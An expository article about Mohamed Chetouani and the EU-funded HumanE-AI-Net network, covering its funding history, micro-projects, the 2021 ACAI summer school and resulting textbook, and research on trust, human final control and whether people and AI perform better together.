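# Mohamed Chetouani and human-centered AI: the HumanE-AI-Net network and the ACAI 2021 lectures

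## Chetouani and the HumanE-AI-Net network

Mohamed Chetouani is a professor at Sorbonne University in Paris who works on robots that interact with people and learn from them. He took part in HumanE-AI-Net, a network of research centres that the European Union funded from September 2020 to August 2024. The network focused on human-centered AI, which is AI designed to strengthen people's abilities and respect their values and control. With three colleagues, he edited the textbook based on the network's 2021 summer school.

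Paul Lukowicz coordinated the network from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). In *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration*, the closing article in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, he compared the aim to a "cognitive exoskeleton" that gives people more strength to do what they want, rather than a better way of doing what they already do. One group in the network built such a system for surgeons who remove pancreatic tumours. It shows them images of the tumour and the surrounding tissue in augmented-reality glasses while they operate. How much control the surgeon keeps is harder to say than the exoskeleton comparison suggests, because whoever decides what appears in the glasses also slightly influences what the surgeon does. Lukowicz described the system but reported no results from operations, so his account does not show whether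 patients did better.

### Signals, robots and teaching

According to a biographical note for one of his talks, Chetouani works on social signal processing, social robotics and interactive machine learning, with applications in education, psychology, psychiatry and the neuroscience of social behaviour. Social signal processing uses computers to measure nonverbal communication, such as tone of voice, gesture and timing. In 2016, for example, Leclère, Chetouani and colleagues published a method for measuring how mothers and infants interact from 3D reconstructions of video. SCAI, the university's AI centre, lists the paper among the selected publications in his profile, *CHETOUANI Mohamed*. Bertamini, Chetouani and colleagues (2025), in a paper listed in ISIR's *Mohamed Chetouani*, found that how the rhythm and melody of a child's voice align with a clinician's early in an autism intervention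 predicts the outcome a year later.

In social robotics, a machine takes part in such an exchange. Interactive machine learning is the study of how the machine can learn from the people it meets, who may give it corrections, demonstrations or instructions. Chetouani calls all of these "teaching signals". He does this work at the Institute for Intelligent Systems and Robotics (ISIR), a laboratory of Sorbonne University and the French national research centre CNRS.

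Before and during the first years of HumanE-AI-Net, he also coordinated ANIMATAS, an EU training network for doctoral researchers that ran from January 2018 to June 2022. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project started from the question "What if children taught robots?" People taught the robots using various machine-learning techniques, and the robots also acted as tutors or fellow pupils. Fifteen doctoral researchers each worked on a thesis about one part of the problem, and schoolteachers advised them from the start. The pandemic moved most classes online and made the planned classroom experiments nearly impossible, so the researchers had to design others, according to CORDIS's *Putting robots into school classrooms*. Looking back on the project there, Chetouani named the training of young researchers as its most important outcome, which seems right given how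 much the pandemic disrupted the experiments.

In 2019 he became president of Sorbonne University's research ethics committee. The post suited him because his own studies involve children and people with neurodevelopmental disorders.

### From a flagship bid to a network

HumanE-AI-Net began as a bid for a much larger research programme. In March 2019, the DFKI press release *HumanE AI* (Urban, 2019) announced that the European Commission had picked the "HumanE AI" proposal from 33 applications in a competition for "Flagship-like" research visions. The winners received about €1 million and one year to prepare a programme for the following decade. Urban argued that Europe needed such a programme because the United States and China were investing heavily, and Europe might otherwise come to depend on AI that fitted its values badly.

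DFKI also led this preparatory project, which had 35 partners, including four large companies, in 17 countries. CORDIS's *Europe’s humane vision for artificial intelligence* gives its goal as AI that "extends rather than replaces human intelligence". The project ran from 1 March 2019 to 30 April 2020, according to a page of the same title by Central European University, a partner. FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI* reported that the partners met at Sorbonne University in June 2019 to outline a research agenda. They held further workshops in Berlin, Brussels and The Hague. The project produced a concept report, *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019), dated 20 November 2019.

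By then another source of money had opened. Research & Innovation's *EU Invests €50 Million to Create Network of Artificial Intelligence Excellence Centres* (2019) announced the Commission's July 2019 call for networks of AI excellence centres. According to the call text in CDE Almería's *H2020 Information and Communication Technologies*, Europe had many leading research centres, but "efforts are scattered", and only closer ties would give them the critical mass to compete internationally. European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* adds the aims of "strategic autonomy" and closer work between universities and industry. The EU was therefore paying to connect its laboratories rather than for human-centered AI as such, and the HumanE AI partners proposed human-centered AI as the theme that would connect them. Their project summary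 promises a "truly Human Centric brand of European AI", and the word "brand" suggests that the phrase had a commercial use as well as a scientific one.

A table of open calls in the French Ministry of Education's *Programme de travail ICT 2018-2020 intégrant les appels 2019/2020* lists €48 million for the networks and €2 million for coordinating them. The deadline it gives is 13 November 2019, a week before the date on the concept report, so the partners were probably writing the proposal and the report at the same time.

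The four winning networks were HumanE-AI-Net, AI4Media, ELISE and TAILOR. CORDIS's *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, the Polish edition of the closing article, gives the official figures for HumanE-AI-Net. The Commission signed the grant on 25 June 2020 and work began on 1 September. The total cost was €12,135,769, of which the EU paid €11,996,875, almost exactly a quarter of the sum set aside for networks. This was a large budget for a research project, but it fell far short of the decade-long effort proposed in the original bid.

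The network ended on 31 August 2024, the date in its CORDIS record. AI-on-Demand Platform's *HumanE AI Network* gives 31 August 2023, as does a page by FBK, an Italian research foundation that was one of the partners. Both dates make sense if the network was first given three years and later a fourth. The EU contribution on FBK's page matches the final amount to the euro, so the extra year apparently brought no extra EU money.

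Sorbonne University's pages put the number of partners at 53. University of Bologna's *HumanE AI Network* lists DFKI and 52 others, including universities, research institutes and companies such as Airbus, Volkswagen, SAP, Philips, Telefónica, ING and Generali. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists 59 participants besides DFKI, or 60 in all, but six of these are affiliated bodies that did work for a partner without signing the grant agreement. Of the other 54, two left before the end. The difference between 54 and 53 probably comes from a change of membership during the project. The right figure is therefore 53 for the consortium as partners usually counted it, and 60 for every organisation that was ever listed.

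### The micro-project

Crowley and Lukowicz saw the risk that a large network would do little joint research, so in the concept report they proposed organising the research around "collaborative micro-projects" that would go beyond networking. HumanE-AI-Net, with its 53 partners, adopted micro-projects as its main way of working.

A micro-project began with a short proposal from researchers at two or more centres, addressing a gap between what those centres could do separately. Under the 2019 plan, each broad research area had its own budget, and proposals were chosen for their quality and their contribution to that area's agenda, without a new application to Brussels. SCAI's *Humane AI Net* describes groups of two to five researchers from several partners, working together for one to six months at one partner's site. Outsiders could join. At the end, the group had to deliver a tangible result,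 which Crowley and Lukowicz said could be a scientific publication, a dataset, a toolbox, a demonstrator, or software built into AI4EU, the EU's shared platform for AI resources.

They argued that this arrangement was faster. A conventional European project fixes its tasks when the partners apply, and AI moves so fast that a task may be out of date by the time anyone starts it. Small groups could take up problems as they emerged "without having to wait for the multi year funding cycles". They were less direct about a second advantage. They were interested in gaps between disciplines, and it is hard to plan four years of joint work for a roboticist and a psychologist who have not yet tried working together.

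In one micro-project at ISIR, Mehdi Khamassi and partners at the Athena Research Center in Greece set out to help robots learn from people who give feedback in different ways. Some people speak up only when the robot makes a mistake, while others praise it for getting things right. Some like a robot that takes the initiative, and others want it to wait for instructions. A robot that misreads these habits will draw the wrong conclusion when a person says nothing. The researchers planned to have the robot learn models of several feedback habits and use them to adjust its reinforcement learning, that is, its learning by trial and reward. They would first derive the best possible solution mathematically, then run simulations to see how close their method came to it. The problem was narrow enough for a micro-project and had a clear test, but finding out whether the method holds up with real people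 over weeks of use would take longer.

In another project there, Gilles Bailly and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland tried to predict how individual users search a screen, so that software could rearrange its menus without confusing them. The partners were extending an earlier collaboration, which may explain how a group could get something done in so short a time. It also suggests that the format favoured people who already knew each other.

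Different kinds of output could meet the requirement for a tangible result. In a micro-project described by AI4Europe, the research institute fortiss and the company German Entrepreneurship interviewed experts about ways to support AI ventures. They delivered one report on the options and another on a first workshop. These reports are tangible results, but of a different kind from a dataset or a working system, and a count of micro-projects would not distinguish between them.

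The network's total output is hard to quantify. Its progress report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on HumanE-AI-Net, states that well over 1,000 people worldwide took part in a series of online events in the first 18 months, up to February 2022. The report is headed March 2022 to August 2023, but the text must be older, because it describes a June 2022 seminar as still in preparation. For the micro-projects, it refers readers to the network's website, where the groups presented their ideas and first results. The closing article mentions "an impressive number of publications" over the full four years but gives no total. It also describes a few more projects: an attempt to estimate air pollution from large datasets instead of expensive roadside sensors, tools against disinformation on social media, and a chatbot to help migrants with official forms. These examples show the range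 of the work, but not how many micro-projects the network completed or how many of the prototypes are still in use.

### Chetouani's part

Chetouani was involved before the network had its name, as one of 14 contributors to the 2019 concept report, whose lead authors were Crowley and Lukowicz. The report does not mark who contributed which passages, so its ideas cannot be attributed to him specifically. He was later the HumanE-AI-Net contact at ISIR and led the laboratory's part of a micro-project on robots that offer people useful information without being asked. His partners were Örebro University in Sweden and SoftBank Robotics Europe, a robot maker that could take part because micro-projects were open to organizations outside the network's 53 members.

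He is also ISIR's contact for the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), and CHAI Workshop's *Mohamed Chetouani* lists him as a member of its management board. The four networks founded AIDA together with VISION, the consortium that coordinated them. It was meant to address the complaint about scattered efforts, since a doctoral student in one country may have no way to take a specialised course in another, or to have it recognised at home. AIDA aimed to share courses and lectures between universities and to design doctoral curricula, and its founders hoped for an eventual charter under which European universities would accept one another's doctoral credits in AI. Chetouani had already spent four years running a doctoral network.

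### After the grant

The network's most lasting result is the annual conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), which it launched in 2022 with the Hybrid Intelligence Centre in the Netherlands. Lukowicz justified the conference by saying that scientific communities are "usually defined by the venues where they publish and meet". Research on people and AI working together had been spread over conferences on machine learning, robotics and human-computer interaction, and a paper that spanned two of these fields could easily fit neither conference.

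The series continued after the grant ended, with a fourth edition in Pisa in June 2025, ten months later. Two Brussels universities and the AI institute FARI organised the fifth, held in Brussels from 6 to 10 July 2026. The University of Pisa and one of the Brussels universities, the Vrije Universiteit, had been members of the network, so the series still relied partly on the old partnership. From the Brussels edition, CERTAIN (2026), a research group on trustworthy AI, reported a workshop on trust in teams of people and machines, and a paper on a method for people and AI to work out causes together.

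Researchers within HHAI have begun to study whether it has created the new community that Lukowicz wanted. In *Characterising HHAI as a Research Field*, Kramer, Oey and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers from the first four conferences and recorded the authors' disciplines, topics, methods and theories. They found a real mixture of fields and both quantitative and qualitative work, though computer science still predominates. They also suggested ways to involve other disciplines more.

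## What the network meant by human values and collaboration

The 2019 concept report by Crowley and Lukowicz gives the fullest account of what the HumanE AI partners wanted. James Crowley, of the French research institute INRIA, drafted most of it, and Chetouani was among the contributors. The partners thought AI could either strengthen individuals and society or concentrate power and wealth in the hands of a few, and that guiding it well would require new science. They treated compliance with European values as a "core research problem, and not simply a boundary condition". A boundary condition is a limit that a design must stay within, such as a maximum weight. Engineers know how to meet that kind of limit, but nobody yet knew how to build a learning system that reliably respects its user's autonomy. The network later updated this agenda.

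### Five research areas

The plan starts with human-in-the-loop learning, in which people guide a system while it learns. A user might tell it "this is wrong because...", or the system might prompt the user to say whether an idea is worth exploring. This is hard with neural networks because they store what they have learned as numbers that people struggle to interpret. Crowley and Lukowicz therefore wanted to combine neural networks with logic and narratives, since people already use stories to explain why things happen.

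Multimodal perception combines data from cameras, microphones and other sensors to interpret people and their surroundings. A system that watches someone working with their hands can make fewer mistakes if it has a model of the whole task, because it can rule out objects and movements that do not belong in it. Training data is a bottleneck, because labelling ten minutes of video in fine detail can take a person ten hours.

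Researchers in human-AI collaboration look for ways to fit AI into what people are already doing. For example, a health assistant should not recommend a walk just as the family sits down to dinner. Avoiding this takes some knowledge of social habits as well as medicine.

Crowley and Lukowicz illustrated societal effects with satellite navigation. Each device recommends a sensible detour around a traffic jam, and each driver can see why. But when thousands of drivers follow such advice, they jam the side streets. Over the years drivers may come to avoid whole areas, which can hurt the economy of poorer neighbourhoods. The example shows that a system can serve every user well and explain itself clearly but still do harm, a problem that a definition of human-centered AI would miss if it considered only the individual user.

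The fifth area is law and ethics. European data protection law, for instance, gives people the right to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and developers have to build software that lets them do so.

### Partners, with one of them in charge

Crowley and Lukowicz distinguished three levels of joint work. In interaction, a person and a system exchange information through speech, gestures or augmented reality. In collaboration, they also cooperate, and the system tracks the person's attention and emotions. In symbiosis, they combine their skills and experience "to achieve something greater together than just by themselves". The levels overlap. The augmented-reality glasses for pancreatic surgeons involve interaction if they only display images, and arguably collaboration if they determine what the surgeon needs to see next. Symbiosis is easier to distinguish because it requires the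 surgeon and the system to achieve better results together than either could alone.

For a partnership, the report also requires that the person and the system share a goal, that each understand the other's abilities and role, and that the person keep final control. The last condition makes this an odd partnership, since a colleague whom one can always overrule is closer to an assistant. It seems to follow from the report's view that an AI system is an artefact and cannot answer for anything, so people may delegate control to it but never responsibility or liability. A person who has to answer for the result needs to be able to step in.

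Lukowicz's later image of a "cognitive exoskeleton" avoids the oddity because an exoskeleton is not a partner and has no goals or understanding of its wearer's role. In the same CORDIS article, however, he called surgery with the glasses "effectively a collaboration between AI and the surgeon", which implies that the AI is a partner.

Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes a continuing dispute among researchers in human-centered AI over whether AI should be a teammate or remain a tool. Critics such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman fear that calling AI a teammate will weaken human oversight. Xu accepts AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, provided that people keep leadership and ultimate authority. This is close to the 2019 position, but it leaves open whether the work improves when people have final authority.

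### Values "by design"

Building values in "by design" has to start before a product exists. In the concept report's method, an engineer first finds out whom the system will affect and what those people value. The engineer then breaks each value down into testable software requirements, decides openly what to do when values conflict, tests the result with the people affected and keeps monitoring it after release.

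Consent shows why the timing matters. If an app collects consent with one tap, withdrawing it should also take one tap, and the company must then be able to find that person's data and stop using it. Engineers therefore have to plan for withdrawal when they first decide how to store data. If a lawyer demands this only after the app is finished, the company may have to rebuild the database and will be tempted to settle for a patch.

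Crowley and Lukowicz also rejected "compliance by design", in which software enforces the law by itself, in favor of "legal protection by design". If a benefits office installed a program that blocked every claim it classed as unlawful, for example, the claimant would have nobody to argue with. Legal protection by design would require the program to show the grounds for its decision and give the claimant a way to contest it. Developers would take the legal norms from democratically made law rather than from their own ethics. Such law also keeps companies that behave well from losing out to those that do not.

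The report itself includes a difficulty for this approach, the Collingridge dilemma. Designers have the most freedom at the start, when they know least about a technology's effects, and lose it as they learn more. Crowley and Lukowicz wanted evaluation to continue throughout a system's life because users' needs, laws and ethical demands change. Such checks could also catch some effects that nobody foresaw. The traffic jams are a further problem because they come from many devices, possibly by different makers, so no engineer working on one product can prevent them. Lukowicz told CORDIS that AI's effects on how people live together should enter the design process "rather than just being something that is imposed afterwards". He is right that late changes are expensive, but some of the rules for effects that appear only when millions of people use a system will have to come afterwards.

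### A "broad, vague wish list"?

The Advanced Course on AI (ACAI), held in October 2021, led to Chetouani's textbook. In the course announcement, which Dignum (2021) circulated as *ACAI2021*, the organisers listed the usual promises of human-centered AI, such as empowerment, privacy, autonomy and non-discrimination. They conceded that, put this way, the idea may look like a "broad, vague wish list" rather than a scientific concept, but argued that it is closely connected to some of the most fundamental challenges of AI.

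That reply does not answer the objection, although hard research problems do follow from the list. For example, people cannot control a system that nobody understands, so the wish for control leads to research on explanation. But a wish list can also raise hard problems, and this list gives no way to tell whether a given system is human-centered, or which of two systems is more so, especially when one protects privacy better and the other makes fewer mistakes.

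Crowley and Lukowicz had already suggested a remedy in 2019, in which researchers would publish test data and measurable targets for each ability they wanted, then compare different ways of reaching those targets. In its report on the first 18 months, which CORDIS published, the network still called a research method for human-centered AI a core challenge, and it had produced only the first components, which were datasets. In *The Advanced Course on Human-Centered AI*, Chetouani, Dignum and colleagues (2023) wrote that even introducing the basic concepts is challenging because they come from so many disciplines.

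Parts of the idea can be made precise, however. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses a five-step scale of human agency, which runs from an AI that handles a task alone to one that cannot function without continuous human involvement. The middle step is "equal partnership", in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. This is close to the 2019 definition of symbiosis and can be tested by experiment.

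### Felt and deserved trust

In the same 18-month report, the network as a whole widened its definition of trustworthiness. It wanted systems that people "feel they understand and are comfortable trusting", rather than systems that "only" meet technical specifications. The word "only" suggests that the specifications still counted. The addition makes sense because a safe system doesn't help people who are afraid to use it. But people can feel they understand a system when they don't, and they can distrust a system that is trustworthy. *The Enterprising and Elusive Prospects of Human-AI Collaboration* (Gadiraju and Balayn, 2025) discusses both over-reliance and under-reliance as common problems.

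Comfortable trust in AI can go wrong in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; extended in 2026) tested AI systems on 100 cases adapted from doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A doctor can often spot a wrong drug, but nothing in the answer shows that a test is missing. If everything the answer does include is correct and clear, the doctor may feel justified in trusting it.

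An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) suggests that trust in an AI is better based on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants made decisions with the help of different AIs, which were all right 66% of the time but differed in this separation. The better the separation, the more likely participants were to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's. On a scale where 0.5 means that confidence carries no information and 1 means perfect separation, each extra 0.1 added about two percentage points to the team's margin over the participant or the AI, whichever was more accurate alone.

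The 2019 concept report called for systems that tell people how uncertain their outputs are. The network's definition would be stronger if it included a test of whether people trust a system more when it is right than when it is wrong, because a survey of how comfortable people feel cannot measure this.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested the promise of symbiosis in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their plan in advance, searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported these experiments. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. This gave 370 comparisons, which they converted to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

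On average, the human-AI combinations clearly beat people working alone (g = 0.64), so AI did strengthen people's abilities, as the network hoped. But the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Much depended on who was stronger to begin with. Where people beat the AI, adding the AI produced a real gain over both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

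| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the AI. If so, deserved trust depends on the user's skill as well as on the system, and it gets harder to achieve as AI becomes better at the task than its users.

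The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the task. It was negative when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although the positive effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Explanations and confidence scores, on which researchers had spent much effort, made no significant difference on average.

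In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision, so the experiments tested something close to the final control that Crowley and Lukowicz required. Where the AI was stronger than the person, that control lowered performance. This does not refute their position, because a hospital may have good reasons to accept lower performance, such as keeping someone responsible or letting a patient object. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the human-AI pair with the unaided person makes sense where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. But final control then has to be defended as a value in its own right rather than as a way to get better results.

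Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covered 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the loss has not clearly grown, but more capable AI has not removed it. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors.

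The update also gives some support to dividing tasks, since results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts. In 2024 only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance. The new finding is a correlation, and tasks that people find easy to divide may simply suit teams better. Still, it fits the older results, in which the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two.

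*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a 2024 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Wu and colleagues later gave 101 US physicians six cases each, some with ordinary resources, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any tool they liked. This time AI improved their treatment plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below leading models on their own. The grading may have cost the physicians points, because it often counted a step as missing when a plan only implied it. But those who used the AI exchanged messages with it fewer than two times per case on average, and they left out many of its good suggestions. If they had adopted all of them, their plans would have been better than both the ones they wrote and the ones GPT-5.4 wrote.

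Mutual understanding is also weak on the machine's side. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations while they worked with AI agents on problems from their own jobs. Of the 692 labelled responses to the agents' output, 66% adopted it unchanged, 19% changed it and 15% rejected it. The researchers then had models predict these reactions. GPT-6 scored 51% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39%, where 100% is perfect. Showing the models more of the earlier work did not reliably improve their predictions. An agent that cannot predict that an architect will redraw its floor plan does not yet understand its role as the 2019 conditions require.

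Results are more encouraging in a simpler setting, the route-choosing task of *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026). The most capable models mostly acted themselves when their route was shorter or equal, and involved the human much more often when the human's route was shorter. They seem able to compare abilities when the comparison depends only on distance, but this is rarely the case in professional work.

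### When the agent works alone

The 2019 plan was based on a person and a system working side by side, but AI agents increasingly work without anyone beside them. The nonprofit METR estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these estimates in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its standard figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, mostly on well-specified software tasks that are tidier than ordinary jobs.

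Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One response is to have a person approve each important step. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) explains why this can give less control than it seems to. Someone who approves a flight with a tight connection sees a reasonable booking, but not the missed meeting that may follow three steps later. The agent can explore many possible plans, but the person sees only the one it proposes. To have meaningful final control, the person needs to see where the alternatives lead. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a human "ceremonially"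 in the loop. It recommends deciding for each task whether the human or the AI has shown more competence, which of them has information the other lacks, and when human review is necessary.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, would use a task's risk and complexity to decide whether AI works alone, assists a person or acts as an adversary that challenges the person's judgement. Partnership would then mean agreeing on the goal, dividing the work rather than sharing every task, and keeping the power to inspect the result or stop the agent. People can still contribute better judgement on open-ended questions, but that advantage may shrink, which would weaken any case for human control that depends on it. The 2019 report's argument from responsibility is stronger because it holds even when the machine does the work better.

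## The 2021 summer school and the book made from it

HumanE-AI-Net organised and hosted the Advanced Course on AI (ACAI) in Berlin in October 2021, with human-centered AI as the theme. EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, sponsors the school in odd-numbered years. The organisers invited researchers to propose tutorials by 15 June, according to the call that APPIA (2021), the Portuguese AI association, circulated. But more than half of the lectures came from the network's own work, so the students mostly heard its view of the subject.

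According to the network's report on CORDIS, 60 students attended in Berlin and 50 online. The four-day school included 14 tutorials, 4 keynotes, a poster session and a mentorship programme. The tutorial topics that Dignum announced in July closely followed the five research areas of the 2019 concept report. She named Yoshua Bengio, Kate Crawford, Yvonne Rogers and Ben Shneiderman as keynote speakers.

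Bengio and Shneiderman spoke at the closing session on 14 October, which was open to everyone and drew about 250 people. Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Shneiderman founded the University of Maryland's laboratory for human-computer interaction. The invitation from Chetouani, Flach and colleagues, *Challenges and Opportunities for Human-Centred AI*, announced a lecture by each speaker, followed by a dialogue moderated by Dignum. University of Regensburg's *Challenges and Opportunities for human-centred AI* (2021) links to a video of the session, but the later textbook has no chapter based on the session. Shneiderman had given another online lecture two days earlier. Its abstract, in TU Wien's *Human-Centered AI* (2021), describes human-centered AI as a synthesis of AI technology with the methods of human-computer interaction.

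### From lecture notes to 21 chapters

The lecturers extended their notes into a textbook, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Chetouani edited with Dignum, Lukowicz and Carles Sierra. It has 429 pages and six parts:

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2 | Learning objectives, conceptual foundations |
| Human-centered machine learning | 7 | Neural networks, transformers, robots that learn from people |
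| Explainable AI | 3 | Methods of explanation, reasons for explaining, visual common sense |
| Ethics, law and society | 5 | Moral philosophy, law for computer scientists, ethical principles, assessment of systems, science fiction |
| Argumentation | 2 | Programs that weigh claims against objections |
| Social simulation | 2 | Simulated populations for testing policies, social AI |

Some tutorials probably became several chapters, since James Crowley wrote three on neural networks. The part on social simulation is relevant to a problem from the 2019 report, the traffic jams caused by navigation devices. Simulating a whole town might reveal these jams, which a test with one driver never would.

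The editors' opening chapter, on pages 3 to 7, describes what the course was meant to teach. In its abstract, Chetouani and colleagues say that students have to draw on AI, human-machine interaction, philosophy, ethics, law and the social sciences, but they do not list the learning objectives there. The later chapters have their own objectives. Readers of Stefan Buijsman's chapter, for example, should know the recent arguments against explaining AI and be able to discuss their merits.

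The preface's definition of human-centered AI closely resembles two others. One sentence is almost the same as a 2018 definition by Andrzej Nowak, Lukowicz and Michał Horodecki, in which AI collaborates with people and empowers them to achieve their goals. The next lines nearly match an IBM definition that *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025) quotes, including the wish to "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities". The main difference is at the end, where IBM lists privacy and the book lists human rights and ethical standards. A definition that a computer company and a publicly funded research network can share almost word for word probably doesn't rule out much, so the organisers' own worry about a "wish list" applies to the book as well.

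### A quarter of the book on neural networks

Six chapters, on pages 39 to 139, have titles that would fit a general course on neural networks. Crowley covers the basics, then generative networks and convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. François Yvon, Camille Guinaudeau and Marc Evrard cover transformers, the design behind today's language models, for text, vision and speech. These chapters take up just under a quarter of the book and three quarters of the part called "Human-Centered Machine Learning". The part's only other chapter is Chetouani's, on robots that learn from people.

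There is a good case for some of this. A lawyer who doesn't know how a neural network stores what it learns won't understand why it is hard to make one explain its decisions. Vision and speech are also part of multimodal perception, one of HumanE-AI-Net's research areas. And the editors were right to give transformers three chapters, because millions of people were using chatbots built on them by the time the book came out in April 2023.

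One objection is that students can learn all this elsewhere. A course on human-centered AI has to teach what other courses leave out, such as how to find out what users need and whether a system helps them. Dignum's announcement listed human-computer interaction among the tutorial topics, and Rogers and Shneiderman both work in that field, yet no chapter is named for it. The order is also awkward, because the ethics comes some 200 pages after the technology, although according to the concept report values were part of the research problem from the start.

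On balance, the argument that readers need background knowledge justifies an introduction to neural networks, but hardly six chapters. Two chapters would have left room to cover the human decisions in machine learning, such as who labels the training data and which mistakes developers penalise most.

### Steels on understanding

The chapter just before these six, by the AI researcher Luc Steels, covers the foundations of human-centered AI. Parts of it also appear in the essay that opens *Foundations for Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI* (Blin, Morbiato and colleagues, 2022), a volume Steels edited for another EU project. In the essay, he says people want human-centered AI to know its users' goals, explain its reasoning, take advice and follow ethical standards. Steels argues that these qualities "will not appear by decree", because they require a system that understands the situation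 it is in.

He starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. Reactive intelligence goes straight from a pattern to a response. In 2022, most people who heard that Frank could not come because his wife had tested positive for something would have filled in "covid" without thinking, since the words so often occurred together. Deliberative intelligence builds a model of the situation: covid is infectious, couples usually live together, and people exposed to it may have to stay at home. Someone with this model can also work out whether Frank could attend a meeting in Australia after a month there without his wife. The model also helps prevent mistakes. If a newly married woman is delighted to have tested positive, "pregnancy" makes more sense than "covid", even though "covid" is the more frequent word.

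Steels describes understanding as the process of building such a model and connecting it to background knowledge, memories and observations. Recipes show why this is hard. The instruction "Add salt and put the lid on the pan" doesn't specify how much salt to add, where to add it or which lid to use. A cook fills these gaps without noticing them, but a kitchen robot has to infer that pans have lids and that "the pan" is the one with the lentils in it.

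The model must also use distinctions that matter for what the person or machine is doing. Steels's example is legal adulthood, which usually begins at 18 but begins at 16 in Scotland and can begin earlier through marriage in Belgium. Nobody could discover when adulthood begins by observing people, because law and custom set it. This is a good argument against learning from camera images alone, but a weaker one against language models, since they learn from text that includes the laws.

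Steels then pointed out that the language model BERT completed both "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ..." with "bird", and argued that neither more data nor a better learning algorithm would fix this kind of failure. He was wrong. Current language models easily handle his examples of the robin, the recipe and the happy newlywed, largely because their developers extended the statistical learning he thought had reached its limits. His proposal to combine fast and slow thinking has held up better, because models that work through a problem in steps before answering do something like deliberation. But they learned to do this from data, whereas Steels expected to need large stores of explicit knowledge and precise grammars.

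AI is still far from meeting his demand that it be aware of its users' goals, as the KOLAB study of professionals at work showed. Steels has also looked for ways to measure understanding. In *An Experiment in Measuring*, Steels, Verheyen and van Trijp study this using cooking robots, which seem a sensible choice because anyone can check whether the robot made the dish.

### Buijsman on whether AI must explain itself

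Buijsman (2023), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, begins *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* by asking whether anyone needs explanations of AI, a question that most work on explainable AI skips. He responds to four recent arguments that people can do without them.

Robbins argues that explanations are either unnecessary or pointless. A strange move by AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, harms nobody, so it needs no explanation. Where a decision could do harm, an explanation helps only if someone already knows which reasons are acceptable. But then, Robbins says, programmers could write those reasons into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman rejects this last step because people can recognise a cat or a good driver, and can tell whether someone else judged on the right grounds, without being able to write down the rules. Researchers turned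 to machine learning because such rules are hard to write.

London compares AI with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and some treatments that made sense in theory harmed patients. He concludes that people should judge algorithms, like drugs, by their results. Buijsman replies that aspirin is a treatment, whereas an algorithm that diagnoses patients is part of making a decision. A doctor who can't explain how a pill works can still say why this patient should take it. The distinction is fair, though Buijsman admits that it leaves a question open, since people may trust a doctor for a good track record rather than for good reasons.

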